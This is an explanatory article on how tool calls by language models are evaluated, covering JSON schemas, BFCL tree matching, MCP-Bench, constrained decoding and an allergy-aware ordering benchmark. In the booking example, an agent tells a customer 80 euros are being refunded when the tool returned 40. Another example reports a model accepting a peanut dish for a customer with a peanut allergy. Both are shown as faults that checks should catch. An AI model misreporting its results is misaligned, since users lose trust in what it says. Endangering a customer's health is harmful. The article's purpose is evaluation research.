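# Levels of evaluation in LLM tool use: surface compliance, schema fidelity, functional correctness and task success

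## What can be checked when a language model uses a tool?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text. It cannot look up a price or delete a database row on its own, so developers connect it to tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a search or a database update, that can be run when the model outputs a request for it. According to the survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), benchmarks first checked the syntax and arguments of single function calls, then whether the model completed a whole task in an interactive setting, and lately also whether it followed safety rules and guidelines along the way. A model can do very well on one of these measurements and badly on another.

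### How a tool call works

For example, a customer types "cancel my Friday booking and tell me the refund" into a booking site's automated assistant. The developer has connected one tool, `cancel_booking(booking_id, reason)`, and the application has placed the customer's two bookings in the model's input: B-417 on Friday and B-418 on Saturday.

The model never receives the tool's code. It receives a schema, which is a machine-readable declaration of the tool's name, its arguments, their types and which of them the caller must supply. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a vocabulary for describing data held in JSON, the plain-text format of named fields and values that much software uses to exchange data. For the booking tool it might look like this:

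```json
{
  "name": "cancel_booking",
  "description": "Cancel one booking and return the refund due.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "booking_id": { "type": "string" },
      "reason": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["booking_id"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

Given this schema and the customer's message, the model can emit a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives its arguments, here `{"booking_id": "B-417", "reason": "customer request"}`. The call is only text. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for its Claude models, the model never runs anything itself; the developer's application runs the operation (or Anthropic's servers do, for a few tools such as web search) and puts the result back into the conversation. In *Function calling*, OpenAI's equivalent guide for its GPT models, the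 arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the application must parse before using them.

In the example, the application runs the cancellation, and the booking system returns `{"status": "cancelled", "refund_eur": 40}`. The application adds this result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then either makes another tool call, which the application also runs, or replies to the customer. The cycle repeats until the model stops calling tools or something else halts it, such as a length limit. A model that runs in such a loop is called an agent, and the full sequence of calls, results and messages in one run is called its trajectory.

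In the simplest arrangement, one developer writes the application, the schema and the tool. The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a standard that lets different people supply them. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's own machine or a remote one. The application, which the protocol calls the host (Claude Desktop and Visual Studio Code are examples), opens a separate connection to each server and requests the name, description and input schema of each tool. It then merges the lists from all servers into a single registry for the model. When the model emits a call, the host routes it to the server that provides the tool and returns the result, so the loop itself is unchanged. Because a server is a self-contained package of schemas and code, it is convenient to have a model write one.

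### Four faulty cancellations

The first level, surface compliance, is whether the output can be parsed and run in the expected format, regardless of its meaning. Suppose the model emits `{"booking_id": "B-417", "reason": "customer request"` without the closing brace. This output fails because the parser raises an error, leaving the application with no call to run.

Now suppose the output is `{"reason": "customer request"}`. This parses, but the schema lists `booking_id` as required, and under JSON Schema's *object* reference a document that lacks a required property is invalid. A validator, which is standard software for comparing data with a schema, rejects the call without any knowledge of bookings. This level is schema validity, and how much it catches depends on how carefully the developer wrote the schema. By default, JSON Schema treats every property as optional and accepts extra ones,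 so if the developer forgot the `required` line, an empty call would be valid.

The third output is `{"booking_id": "B-418", "reason": "customer request"}`. Both fields are present and have the right type, so the validator accepts the call, and the server cancels the customer's Saturday booking without an error. A stricter schema would not have helped much. According to JSON Schema's own guide, a schema cannot express certain constraints because it cannot contain arbitrary code, so validating complex data will need a second, semantic phase, probably in a general-purpose programming language. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal since accepted into the Model Context Protocol standard, gives the example of a flight-booking tool. The schema can check that the departure date follows a certain pattern, but not that the date is in the future.

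The tool's own code can detect a past date. The Saturday cancellation is harder to detect, because B-418 is a real booking that the customer is entitled to cancel. The mistake shows up only when somebody compares the call with what the customer wanted. That comparison belongs to the level of functional correctness, where a call has to give the expected result, and somebody must record that result in advance.

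In the last case, the agent makes the right call and the application cancels B-417. The result gives a refund of 40 euros, but the agent tells the customer that 80 euros are on their way. Every check on the call passes, so only a check of task success, which judges at the end of the run whether the user's whole request has been fulfilled, can catch this fault. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, meaning the final state of the environment. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. With the wrong refund, the database is correct but the message is false, so a check that inspected only the database would miss the error. For this request, a task-level check needs to confirm that B-417 is cancelled, that B-418 is untouched and that the reply gives the refund as 40 euros.

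Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund conversation combines three kinds of check. One checks in the stored records whether the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. Another checks for particular tool calls, including an identity check and a refund of no more than 100. An LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an output is acceptable, rates the wording of the reply and whether it is based on the policy the agent looked up.

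The faults also differ in whether the agent gets a chance to recover. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, a malformed request or an unknown tool name produces a protocol error, which the application may or may not pass on to the model. Invalid arguments and breaches of business rules produce an ordinary tool result with an error flag, which the application should pass on so that the model can correct itself. Earlier wording was ambiguous about how to treat invalid arguments. The proposal that settled this describes the code editor Cursor typically sending flight dates in 2024 and repeating the same failing request three times because the model never received the reason for the failure. An agent that omits `booking_id` may therefore correct the call on the next turn of the loop and still complete the task. The Saturday cancellation returns no error, so nothing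 prompts the agent to look again.

### Scoring a call and scoring a tool

In all four cases, the tool worked correctly and the model's use of it was being evaluated. Researchers also evaluate tools that models write. The model gets a description of a need, such as letting customers cancel bookings, and must write both the schema and the working code. Researchers check this code mainly with unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run one function on set inputs and compare the result with an expected output.

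A unit test for `cancel_booking` might set up a test database in which cancelling booking B-417 gives a refund of 40 euros, call the tool with B-417, and check that it returns a confirmation and the number 40. A second test might use a nonexistent booking's identifier and check for an error. A third might cancel B-417 twice and check that there is no second refund. Code that passes the first test can easily fail the third, so a tool's score depends a good deal on whether the test writers thought of awkward inputs. A tool that passes all three may still fail on inputs that nobody tried.

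An evaluator can use unit tests to check either a model's call, by running it against a trusted tool, or a tool the model wrote, by running trusted calls against it.

*Tool-Genesis* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, March 2026), a benchmark for models that write tools, introduced the division into four levels: surface compliance, semantic interface fidelity, functional correctness and downstream task utility. The levels also apply to models that call existing tools, though the meaning of the second changes somewhat. A call either passes or fails validation against the tool's declared schema. A model that writes a tool also writes its schema, so it has no existing schema to satisfy, and the benchmark instead measures how closely the model's interface resembles a reference interface. The term schema fidelity covers both measurements, but finding that 90% of calls are valid is quite different from finding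 that an interface has a similarity of 0.90 to the reference.

### Why one pass mark is not enough

A benchmark that reports only whether the task succeeded counts the missing brace, the missing identifier, the Saturday cancellation and the wrong refund as the same failure. Xia and colleagues call this a "black box" and point out that, for written tools, it mixes misunderstood requirements with interface errors, bugs in the code and incorrect use of a working tool.

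The repairs for these faults have little in common. For the first two, a developer can switch on a setting such as OpenAI's strict mode, which makes the model's calls follow the schema. Strict mode would not prevent the Saturday booking error, because B-418 is a valid string. OpenAI's guide also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows, which might help with this error. If the customer has opened the Friday booking on the screen, the code can supply `booking_id` itself, so the model cannot choose the wrong one. Neither measure addresses the false refund. To prevent that, the application could display the amount directly from the tool result instead of relying on the model to repeat it.

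Customers care only about the end result, and someone choosing between two finished products may need only the task-level score. Separate scores for each level are worth the effort when a team has to improve a system, because knowing that half the tasks fail does not help the team decide which of these repairs to make.

### Gated scores and their denominators

A benchmark with several levels needs a rule for which items to check at each. After the first level, gated scoring checks only the items that passed the previous level. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks that each need one tool call, the model's call parses in 98 tasks, is also schema-valid in 95, and is also correct in 70, and the agent goes on to complete the task in 50.

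| Level | Tasks passing | Unconditional rate (of all 100 tasks) | Conditional rate (of tasks that passed the level before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface compliance | 98 | 98% | 98/100 = 98.0% |
| Schema validity | 95 | 95% | 95/98 = 96.9% |
| Functional correctness | 70 | 70% | 70/95 = 73.7% |
| Task success | 50 | 50% | 50/70 = 71.4% |

The two columns of rates describe the same run. The unconditional rates give the share of all tasks that reached each level. The conditional rates show where tasks fail. Almost no tasks fail because of formatting, about a quarter of the valid calls are wrong, and more than a quarter of the tasks with a correct call still fail afterwards. The product of the four conditional rates is the overall rate of 50%.

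One paper could report functional correctness for this run as 70% and another as 73.7%, and both would be right. The gap is small only because few calls fail early. A second invented model makes 60 calls that parse, of which 50 are valid and 45 are correct. Its conditional rate for correctness is 45/50, or 90%, compared with 73.7% for the first model, but its unconditional rate is only 45%, compared with 70%. A reader who took one model's conditional rate from one paper and the other's unconditional rate from another could rank either model first. Even two conditional rates are a poor basis for comparison across papers, because each covers only the tasks on which that model made a valid call. The second model's 50 valid calls may come from the easiest tasks, in which case its 90% would fall if somebody repaired its formatting.

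Ungated scoring checks every item at every level, even if the item failed an earlier one, so its totals can differ from those of gated scoring. Three of the first model's calls parse but fail validation. Suppose two of them name the right booking but add a field, `"notify": true`, which the schema forbids and the booking system ignores. If the evaluator runs them anyway, both cancel the Friday booking, and the ungated count of correct calls is 72, compared with a gated count of 70. Dividing 72 by 95 would not give a conditional rate, because two of the 72 calls are not among the 95 that passed validation.

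Success at one level need not depend on success at the level below. In one setting tested by Xia and colleagues, where the model could run and repair its code, tools written by the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model family, scored 0.686 for compliance with the required format and 0.722 for similarity to the reference interface. The second score could exceed the first only if some servers that failed the format check still scored above zero for their interfaces.

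## How do benchmarks decide that a single call is right?

A program can check a tool call by parsing the output, looking up the tool's name, validating the arguments against the schema, running the call, and comparing the call or its result with a reference, in that order. The first three checks need only the rules of the format and a list of the available tools with their schemas. Running the call requires a working tool. The comparison requires a reference call, which someone has to write for every item as the right answer.

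*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes two modes for getting a call from a model. In prompt mode, the evaluator puts the tool descriptions in the model's input as plain text and extracts the call from the raw reply. In native function-calling mode, tools and calls have their own fields in the programming interface, and the server that hosts the model translates between those fields and the model's text. The server needs a parser suited to each model, and a badly matched one can make a good call look malformed. *Notation Matters* (2026), a study of compact alternatives to JSON, used prompt mode and parsed the entire reply strictly, so a correct call with a friendly sentence in front of it would presumably have failed parsing.

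### Three rates that need no reference

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 104 tasks, using 28 live MCP servers with 250 tools in total. One task is to plan a week-long hiking and camping loop from Denver, with the three nearest suitable parks, driving times, weather and visitor-centre hours. The tools are not named in the request. Every task also came with ten irrelevant servers, which added more than 100 tools that the agent did not need.

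Nobody could write down the one right list of calls for such a request, so Wang and colleagues computed three rates from the logs alone. Let N be the total number of calls, V the number that name an available tool, S the number of those V calls whose arguments match the tool's schema, and X the number of all N calls that return a valid result without a runtime error.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
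| Name validity | V / N |
| Schema compliance | S / V |
| Execution success | X / N |

Schema compliance is calculated only over calls that name a real tool, while name validity and execution success are calculated over all calls. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, of which 48 name a real tool, 45 also fit the schema, and 46 run without an error. Its name validity is 48/50 (96%), its schema compliance is 45/48 (93.75%), and its execution success is 46/50 (92%). More calls can run than pass validation because some tools accept arguments that their schemas forbid.

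This seems to have happened in the real runs. Meta's Llama 3.2 90B named an available tool in 99.6% of its calls and matched the schema in 85.0% of those, or about 85% of all calls. Yet 90.9% of its calls ran successfully, so about 6% appear to have failed validation and run anyway. This estimate is rough because the published rates are averages over two settings.

The Saturday cancellation from the booking example would not lower any of the three rates, because it names a real tool, fits the schema and runs without an error. To assess the quality of the work, Wang and colleagues used an LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini. The judge received a more explicit version of the task than the agent had seen, along with an analysis of which calls depend on which. It rated each run from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including whether the arguments were right and whether the run fulfilled the task. The researchers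 had it repeat the rating five times with the criteria in shuffled order, then averaged the ratings and rescaled them to between 0 and 1.

| Model | Name validity | Schema compliance | Execution success | Parameter accuracy (judged) | Task fulfilment (judged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 99.1% | 0.749 | 0.677 |
| o3 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.726 | 0.641 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 98.3% | 92.8% | 0.587 | 0.394 |
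| GPT-4o mini | 97.5% | 98.1% | 93.9% | 0.544 | 0.374 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 99.6% | 85.0% | 90.9% | 0.427 | 0.293 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.1% | 89.4% | 90.9% | 0.310 | 0.261 |

Across the 20 models, name validity ranged from 96.0% to 100%, schema compliance from 85.0% to 99.9%, and execution success from 86.2% to 99.1%. Fifteen models exceeded 95% schema compliance. Judged task fulfilment ranged from 0.261 to 0.677.

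The judged scores are ratings, so GPT-5's score of 0.677 does not mean that it completed 68% of the tasks, and a gap of 0.4 in a rating can't be compared directly with a gap of 15 percentage points in a rate. Comparing pairs of models is safer. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are one point apart on schema compliance, but the judge rated task fulfilment at 0.394 for GPT-4o and 0.677 for GPT-5. Llama 3.2 90B had the lowest schema compliance of any model but scored higher than the smaller Llama on every judged measure.

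The benchmark's overall score hides some of this. The published totals fit an equal average of four parts: the three rule-based rates combined, and the judged scores for task completion, tool usage and planning. The rule-based part contributes about 0.25 to GPT-5's total of 0.749 and about 0.23 to Llama 3.1 8B's total of 0.428. That is only about 0.02 of the 0.32 difference between them, so the judged columns are more useful for telling the models apart.

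### Matching trees against accepted values

A narrower request makes a reference answer practical. Patil, Mao and colleagues built *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, which has been in use since 2024 and has become the standard benchmark for single calls. In a basic item, the model receives a user's request and one or more tool descriptions and must output the right call. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes the four kinds of item (simple, multiple, parallel and parallel multiple), which differ in how many tools the model can choose from and how many calls it has to make.

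The evaluator compares the call's structure with the recorded answer instead of running every tool, so the benchmark can grow to thousands of tools. It first converts the call into an abstract syntax tree (AST), the form compilers and interpreters use to process program text. The tool's name is at the top of the tree, each argument is a branch, and the argument's value is attached to that branch. The tree leaves out spaces and punctuation, so different ways of typing the same call produce the same tree.

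One BFCL item offers a tool called `github_star`, which retrieves the star histories of code repositories, a measure of their popularity over time. Its schema requires `repos`, a string of repository names separated by commas. An optional argument, `aligned`, takes true or false and puts the histories on a common timeline. The recorded answer is:

```json
{"github_star": {
  "repos": ["ShishirPatil/gorilla,gorilla-llm/gorilla-cli"],
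  "aligned": [true]
}}
```

The square brackets hold the accepted values for each argument. BFCL keeps these lists in a separate folder named `possible_answer`, according to NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluation Type*, a guide to running the benchmark. Here each list has a single entry, but the authors can add more. Now suppose the model outputs this call:

```python
github_star(aligned=True, repos="ShishirPatil/gorilla,gorilla-llm/gorilla-cli")
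```

The checker first confirms that the tool's name matches, then that the required argument, `repos`, is present. Next it checks the argument types, which are a string and a true/false value, as the schema requires. Finally it finds both values in the list of accepted values, so the call passes. A plain text comparison would reject the call because its arguments are in a different order from the recorded answer, but tree matching allows for this, as *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) notes.

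A second model outputs this:

```python
github_star(repos="ShishirPatil/gorilla", aligned=True)
```

A schema validator would accept the call, because the name, the required argument and the types are all valid. The call fails at the last step because the model has dropped the second repository, and the shortened string is not among the accepted values. The lists of accepted values let BFCL check functional correctness as well as schema validity without running anything.

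The type rules are strict. A call with `aligned="true"` would fail because the quotation marks turn the value into a string. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) adds that the order of items inside a list matters, and that an item requiring several calls is correct only if every call is correct. A model that looks up the weather correctly in two cities but misspells the third scores zero for the item.

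Small models now do fairly well on this test. In *ProCredit* (2026), models with 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 85.7% and 87.2% on single-turn tree matching before the study's additional training, although both scored only about 52% on BFCL's multi-turn conversations, which are scored differently. A quoted "overall" BFCL score needs more care because the official software, documented in Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, counts any category the user skipped as zero in its summary columns.

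### Running the call

BFCL also has items for which the evaluator runs both the model's call and a reference call and compares the outputs. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial adaptation of the benchmark for another testing framework, reproduces one such item. A user has a loaded die that shows a six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The tool, `calc_binomial_probability`, takes the number of trials `n`, the number of successes `k` and the probability of success `p`. The reference call is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which returns about 0.0013. For this item, the output of the model's call has to match the reference output exactly.

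A model could also count the rolls that are not sixes and call the tool with `n=20, k=15, p=0.4`. Fifteen non-sixes in 20 rolls is the same event as five sixes, so the user gets the right probability. Tree matching against the reference values would reject this call, but an executable check can accept it, as long as rounding does not change the last digit. Execution also exposes problems that tree matching cannot detect, such as a tool that crashes on a value its schema permits, or an outside service that has changed since the item was written.

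Results from live web services vary from day to day, so an exact match with a stored result would soon fail. According to *Reasoning through Exploration*, the evaluator checks these items for a valid request and a response with the right structure. This test is weaker than an exact match because a request for the wrong currency's exchange rate would probably return a response with the same structure. Execution is also inconvenient to set up, since NVIDIA tells users to obtain keys for four outside services before running these categories.

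The most direct evidence on how well tree matching agrees with execution comes from BFCL's predecessor, *Gorilla*. Patil, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write calls to machine-learning libraries and examined 100 of its outputs by hand. Tree matching and the human checkers accepted the same 78 outputs. When the researchers ran the code, 72 of the 100 worked. They attribute the difference of six to outside factors and to the supporting code around the call, such as commands that install packages or set environment variables, and not to wrong calls.

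In this sample, tree matching was therefore closer to human judgement than execution. But the sample covers only one model and one kind of call, in which most arguments are fixed names of repositories and models. It gives little reason to expect the same agreement for an argument such as the text of an email.

BFCL's scores for the two checks can differ considerably for the same model. In *Hammer* (2024), which reproduces the September 2024 leaderboard, an early-2024 version of GPT-4 scored 85.5% on tree matching and 89.3% on execution. The much smaller Hammer-7B scored 78.7% and 89.7%, well behind GPT-4 on the first check and slightly ahead on the second. *ChatGLM* (2024) found that the execution score rose smoothly with model size within its own family of models, but overall accuracy did not. The choice of check can therefore change a ranking, although these comparisons do not measure how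 often the checks agree, because the two checks cover different items.

### When no call is the right answer

If a customer asks the booking assistant for tomorrow's weather and its only tool is `cancel_booking`, the assistant should not call anything. BFCL tests this with irrelevance items, in which none of the offered tools suits the request. The evaluator tries to decode a call from the output, and the model passes if there is none.

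As a side effect, this rule also counts output the evaluator cannot decode as no call. A model that wrongly tries to cancel a booking but garbles the syntax would pass. A high irrelevance score therefore means little for a model that often fails to produce parsable calls on ordinary items.

A model that never calls a tool would score 100% on irrelevance, so BFCL pairs these items with relevance items, in which a suitable tool is available and the model should call it. *Hammer* reports that the same early-2024 GPT-4 scored 97.6% on relevance but only 61.4% on irrelevance, so it was too quick to call tools. The smaller xLAM-7B scored 80.5% on relevance and 79.8% on irrelevance. The relevance scores in *Hammer* are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a set of only 41 items, in which each item would change a model's score by 2.4 points.

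### Equally good calls that do not match

The main objection to reference calls is that they reject good answers the authors did not foresee. In the `github_star` item, a model could list the same two repositories in the opposite order. The tool would presumably return the same histories, but the string would differ from the only accepted value, so the call would fail.

BFCL allows for different valid answers by lengthening its lists of accepted values. This works well when an argument has a few predictable forms, such as "NYC" and "New York City", but not for the subject line of an email, which has too many acceptable wordings to list. The verdicts are repeatable and cost almost nothing to produce. *Notation Matters* calls BFCL the most reproducible of the four benchmarks it used, because tree matching avoids the expense and variation of an LLM judge.

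Other benchmarks relax the comparison itself. *UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts the model's call and the reference to a standard form and checks for an exact match. If there is none, it accepts a call whose ROUGE-L similarity to the reference is at least 0.7. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps, relative to the lengths of the texts.

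Scoring by text similarity is sensible for a free-text argument, such as the reason for a cancellation, but risky for identifiers. The right arguments for the booking request can be written as "booking_id B-417 reason customer request". If B-418 replaces B-417, four of the five words still match, which gives a similarity of 0.8. An evaluator that compares the arguments as one text would therefore pass the Saturday cancellation.

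Liang and colleagues report a strict parameter score, which requires exact values, alongside the flexible one, so readers can see how much of a result depends on leniency. Their metric names can be misleading, though. Their headline result is 93.0% "Strict Precision" for an 8-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned, choosing among 20 candidate tools. Strict Precision requires the right number of calls and the right tool names but ignores the arguments, so an agent that cancelled the wrong booking every time could still score 100%.

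Items in *ComplexFuncBench* (2025) need about five calls on average, so the evaluator first pairs each of the model's calls with the most suitable reference call. It can then treat a pair as equivalent if the calls match exactly, if they produce the same response from the service, or if GPT-4o judges them to be equivalent. Comparing responses would accept the reversed list of repositories. It works less well for tools that change something, because a tool that replies only "done" gives the same response whether it has cancelled the right booking or the wrong one.

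The right amount of leniency depends on the argument. Identifiers, dates and amounts of money should match exactly once the evaluator has standardised their format, while free text needs some tolerance. A single similarity threshold for the whole call will be too loose for a booking number or too tight for free text.

### From one pass rate to separate scores

Scoring a call in stages predates BFCL. Gorilla (2023) came with a dataset of 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three online collections. Patil, Zhang and colleagues decided against unit tests because more than 40 of these models can classify an image, and a test cannot easily establish which one the call was meant to load. Instead, they checked whether the language model's call formed part of the syntax tree of a recorded call, ignoring optional arguments.

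They also divided the failures into hallucinations, where the call matches nothing in the database because the model has invented a tool, and errors, where the call exists but does not suit the request. Correct calls, hallucinations and errors add up to 100%.

Counting hallucinations and errors separately shows changes that a single pass rate would not. On one of the three collections, GPT-3.5 without any documentation got 48.4% of the calls right, hallucinated in 18.8% and made errors in 32.8%. When a keyword search added one document to each request, hallucinations fell to 7.0%, but errors rose to 54.8% and accuracy dropped to 38.2%. With the documents, the model invented fewer tools but probably chose real, unsuitable ones more often.

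API-Bank, also from 2023, widened the scope to searching for a tool, planning and composing the reply, all with simulated tools. T-Eval and ToolEyes followed in 2024. According to a 2026 survey by Hu and colleagues, T-Eval breaks tool use into intermediate steps and scores the decisions along the way, while ToolEyes distinguishes between misunderstanding the user's intention, faulty formatting and choosing the wrong tool. Later researchers built on such sub-skill scores to develop methods for tracing a failure to one level.

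The survey sorts later benchmarks into three levels. The first, tool usage correctness, covers whether a model makes valid calls, finds the right tool in a large collection, makes no call when none is appropriate, and can pass the output of one call into the next. Gorilla, API-Bank, T-Eval, ToolEyes and BFCL belong to this level. The second, task completion, covers problems where the model uses tools to reach a definite end product, such as a mathematical answer or a repaired program. The third, tool-driven interaction, covers websites, computers and workplace systems that change as the agent acts on them.

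The first of these levels covers surface compliance, schema validity and the functional correctness of a call. The other two cover task success and differ in whether the environment changes during the run. The survey assigns whole benchmarks to levels, but MCP-Bench both validates each call and judges the finished task, so it would fit more than one level.

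## How much does a schema-valid call tell about a correct one?

In MCP-Bench, GPT-4o and GPT-5 were only one point apart on schema compliance but far apart on judged task fulfilment. Developers can enforce schema compliance with constrained decoding, which restricts the model's next tokens so that its output must fit a given schema. To test the effect on correctness, researchers can send a model the same requests with and without the constraint, and count how many more calls are valid and how many more are correct.

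### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and the software picks one, so the output can be missing a brace.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains how the constrained version works. The software first converts the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text that fits the schema. After each token, it uses the grammar to determine which tokens may come next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, if a schema has a single numeric field called `value`, an opening brace is allowed at the start of the output but not after the model has written `{"val`.

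If p(t) is the model's probability for token t and V is the set of legal tokens at that step, the new probability of a legal token is:

```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all tokens u in V)
```

In the booking example, suppose the model has written `{"booking_id": "B-41` and gives a probability of 0.5 to the digit 8, 0.3 to the digit 7, and 0.2 to tokens that are illegal inside a JSON string, such as a line break. The software removes the illegal tokens and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.8, so 8 rises to 0.625 and 7 to 0.375. The odds are still five to three in favour of the wrong booking. The formula divides every legal token's probability by the same number, so at any step it can't change the odds between a right value and a wrong one if both are legal. A developer could list the customer's two bookings as the only permitted values, which would rule out an invented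 B-999 but still allow both B-417 and B-418.

The guarantee of form also has exceptions, and OpenAI lists refusals, outputs cut off by the length limit, and unsupported JSON Schema features. Training alone brought a 2024 version of GPT-4o to 93% on OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, and adding the constraint brought it to 100%. But OpenAI warns in the same announcement that the model can still make mistakes in the values. Anthropic now promises required fields and correct types for a subset of JSON Schema (*Structured outputs*) and applies the same technique to the inputs of tool calls (*Strict tool use*).

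Checking meaning is harder to automate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator that checks calls before any real tool runs. In their example, a stock-price tool's description specifies a ticker symbol, so "Apple Inc." is a valid string but the correct argument is "AAPL". On a set of single calls from BFCL, the simulator caught every syntactic error in the arguments. It used a helper language model to check for errors of meaning and caught between 63% and 71% of them, depending on the model.

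### Three hundred restaurant orders

In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) tested how much can still go wrong when a model's output is schema-valid. Li's benchmark, OrderBench, has 300 restaurant requests, 30 in each of ten categories such as simple orders, allergy conflicts and unavailable items. The menu has seven items. The model must convert each request into a JSON object that contains the ordered items, the customer's allergies and dietary constraints, and a status (accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety). Li wrote the requests from templates and coded the right answers by hand.

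Four open models answered every request twice, for a total of 2,400 calls. In prompt-only mode, the prompt contained the schema as text and asked for JSON. In schema mode, the prompt was the same, but the provider also enforced the schema.

The main measure, semantic success, is a strict form of functional correctness. An accepted order must match the recorded answer exactly in status, items, quantities, sizes, additions, removals and special instructions, and must preserve the customer's stated constraints. If the restaurant should not accept the order as it stands, the model must give the right status, leave the list of items empty and record the constraints exactly.

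| Model | Schema validity (prompt-only → schema mode) | Semantic success (prompt-only → schema mode) | Unsafe acceptance (prompt-only → schema mode) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B-fast | 100% → 100% | 83.0% → 81.3% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.7% → 100% | 31.7% → 36.0% | 13.3% → 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% → 100% | 31.3% → 30.7% | 15.0% → 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.7% → 100% | 0.0% → 2.0% | 45.0% → 41.7% |

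In schema mode, every model scores 100% on schema validity, but semantic success ranges from 2.0% to 81.3%. The validity score on this test therefore doesn't help in choosing between models.

Schema mode increased valid orders most for Llama-3.1-8B, which produced 94 more out of 300 but only 13 more correct ones. To check whether the differences in correct orders could be chance, Li used McNemar's test, which uses only the requests where the two modes had different outcomes. Gemma-2-2B got no orders right in prompt-only mode and six right in schema mode, so all six changes were improvements. If improvements and setbacks were equally likely, six changes in the same direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, the value Li reports. Gemma's improvement is therefore probably real, although getting 2% of orders right is useless in practice. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B has a p-value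 of 0.117, so chance could explain it, and the small declines for the other two models are well within chance.

One of the requests is "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado." In simplified form, the right answer lists two different items:

```json
[{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": ["avocado"]},
 {"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 1, "add": []}]
```

In schema mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B combined them:

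```json
[{"item": "vegan bowl", "quantity": 2, "add": ["avocado"]}]
```

Both lists fit the schema, since the quantity is a whole number and avocado is a permitted addition. A stricter schema could limit every quantity to 1, but the model could still list two separate bowls with avocado. The model applied the word "only" to the wrong bowl, and schema validation can't catch that because the schema does not contain the customer's sentence. In this category of 30 requests, GPT-OSS succeeded on 70% in schema mode, Qwen3 on 7%, and the two smaller models on none.

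Some errors, such as an extra portion of avocado, are minor, so Li counts unsafe acceptances separately. These are orders that the model accepts even though they conflict with a stated allergy or diet, or include an item or modification that the restaurant does not offer. For example, Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer who had just mentioned a peanut allergy. Schema mode reduced unsafe acceptances for Llama-3.1-8B (p = 0.001) and Gemma (p = 0.013), with no significant change for the other two models.

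The published rates understate this risk because they are calculated over all 300 requests. Every unsafe acceptance fell in the five categories that involve allergies, diets or unavailable items, which together contain 150 requests. Gemma's 41.7% rate in schema mode is 125 orders, or 83% of those 150.

The semantic scores, on the other hand, probably make the models look worse than they are. GPT-OSS failed 19 of the 30 dietary conflicts in schema mode, but it gave the wrong status on only four of all 300 requests. At least 15 of the 19 failures therefore had the right status and must have had errors in the list of items or the recorded constraints. An order that omits a default size also fails, although a kitchen could still prepare it. The requests are synthetic and last a single turn, the menu is tiny, and Li tried one prompt with one provider, so the rates should not be read as forecasts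 for a real restaurant or for the strongest commercial models. They do show that a perfect validity score is compatible with almost any level of correctness.

### What a repaired format is worth

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran a similar comparison on actual tool calls, using BFCL's tree matching to decide which were correct. Each model answered 40 simple requests in each of five repetitions, first in its native format and then under a schema constraint.

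| Model | Format validity, native → constrained | BFCL accuracy, native → constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.555 → 0.555 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.545 → 0.545 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 → 1.000 | 0.520 → 0.575 |

For Llama and Mistral, the constraint had no format errors to repair, and accuracy did not change. For Qwen3-8B, validity rose by 0.155 and accuracy by 0.055, so of the 200 scored answers, 31 more were valid and 11 more were correct.

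Format still matters, because an extra 11 correct calls in 200 is a real gain for users even if the model has not become any better at choosing functions or arguments. The constraint probably fixed calls that already had the right function and arguments but that the application could not parse. Verma favours this explanation, but cautiously, because the totals don't show which individual answers changed. Running the malformed calls anyway would show more directly how many had the right function and arguments.

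For Qwen3-8B, the share of valid calls that were correct fell from 61.5% (104 of 169) in the native format to 57.5% (115 of 200) under the constraint, assuming that no invalid call counted as correct. Reporting accuracy only among valid calls would therefore make the constraint look harmful, even though it produced more correct calls.

The accuracies in Verma's table are strangely low. Zhang and colleagues report 82.25% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model, on BFCL's simple items. Something in Verma's set-up may have lowered all three models' scores, so the differences within the table are more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

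The same experiment included BFCL's irrelevance items, where the correct response is to make no call. Qwen3-8B made no call on 91.5% of them and Llama on 79.0%, but Mistral did so on only 46.0%, despite its perfect format. A validator cannot catch unnecessary calls, because they can still be valid.

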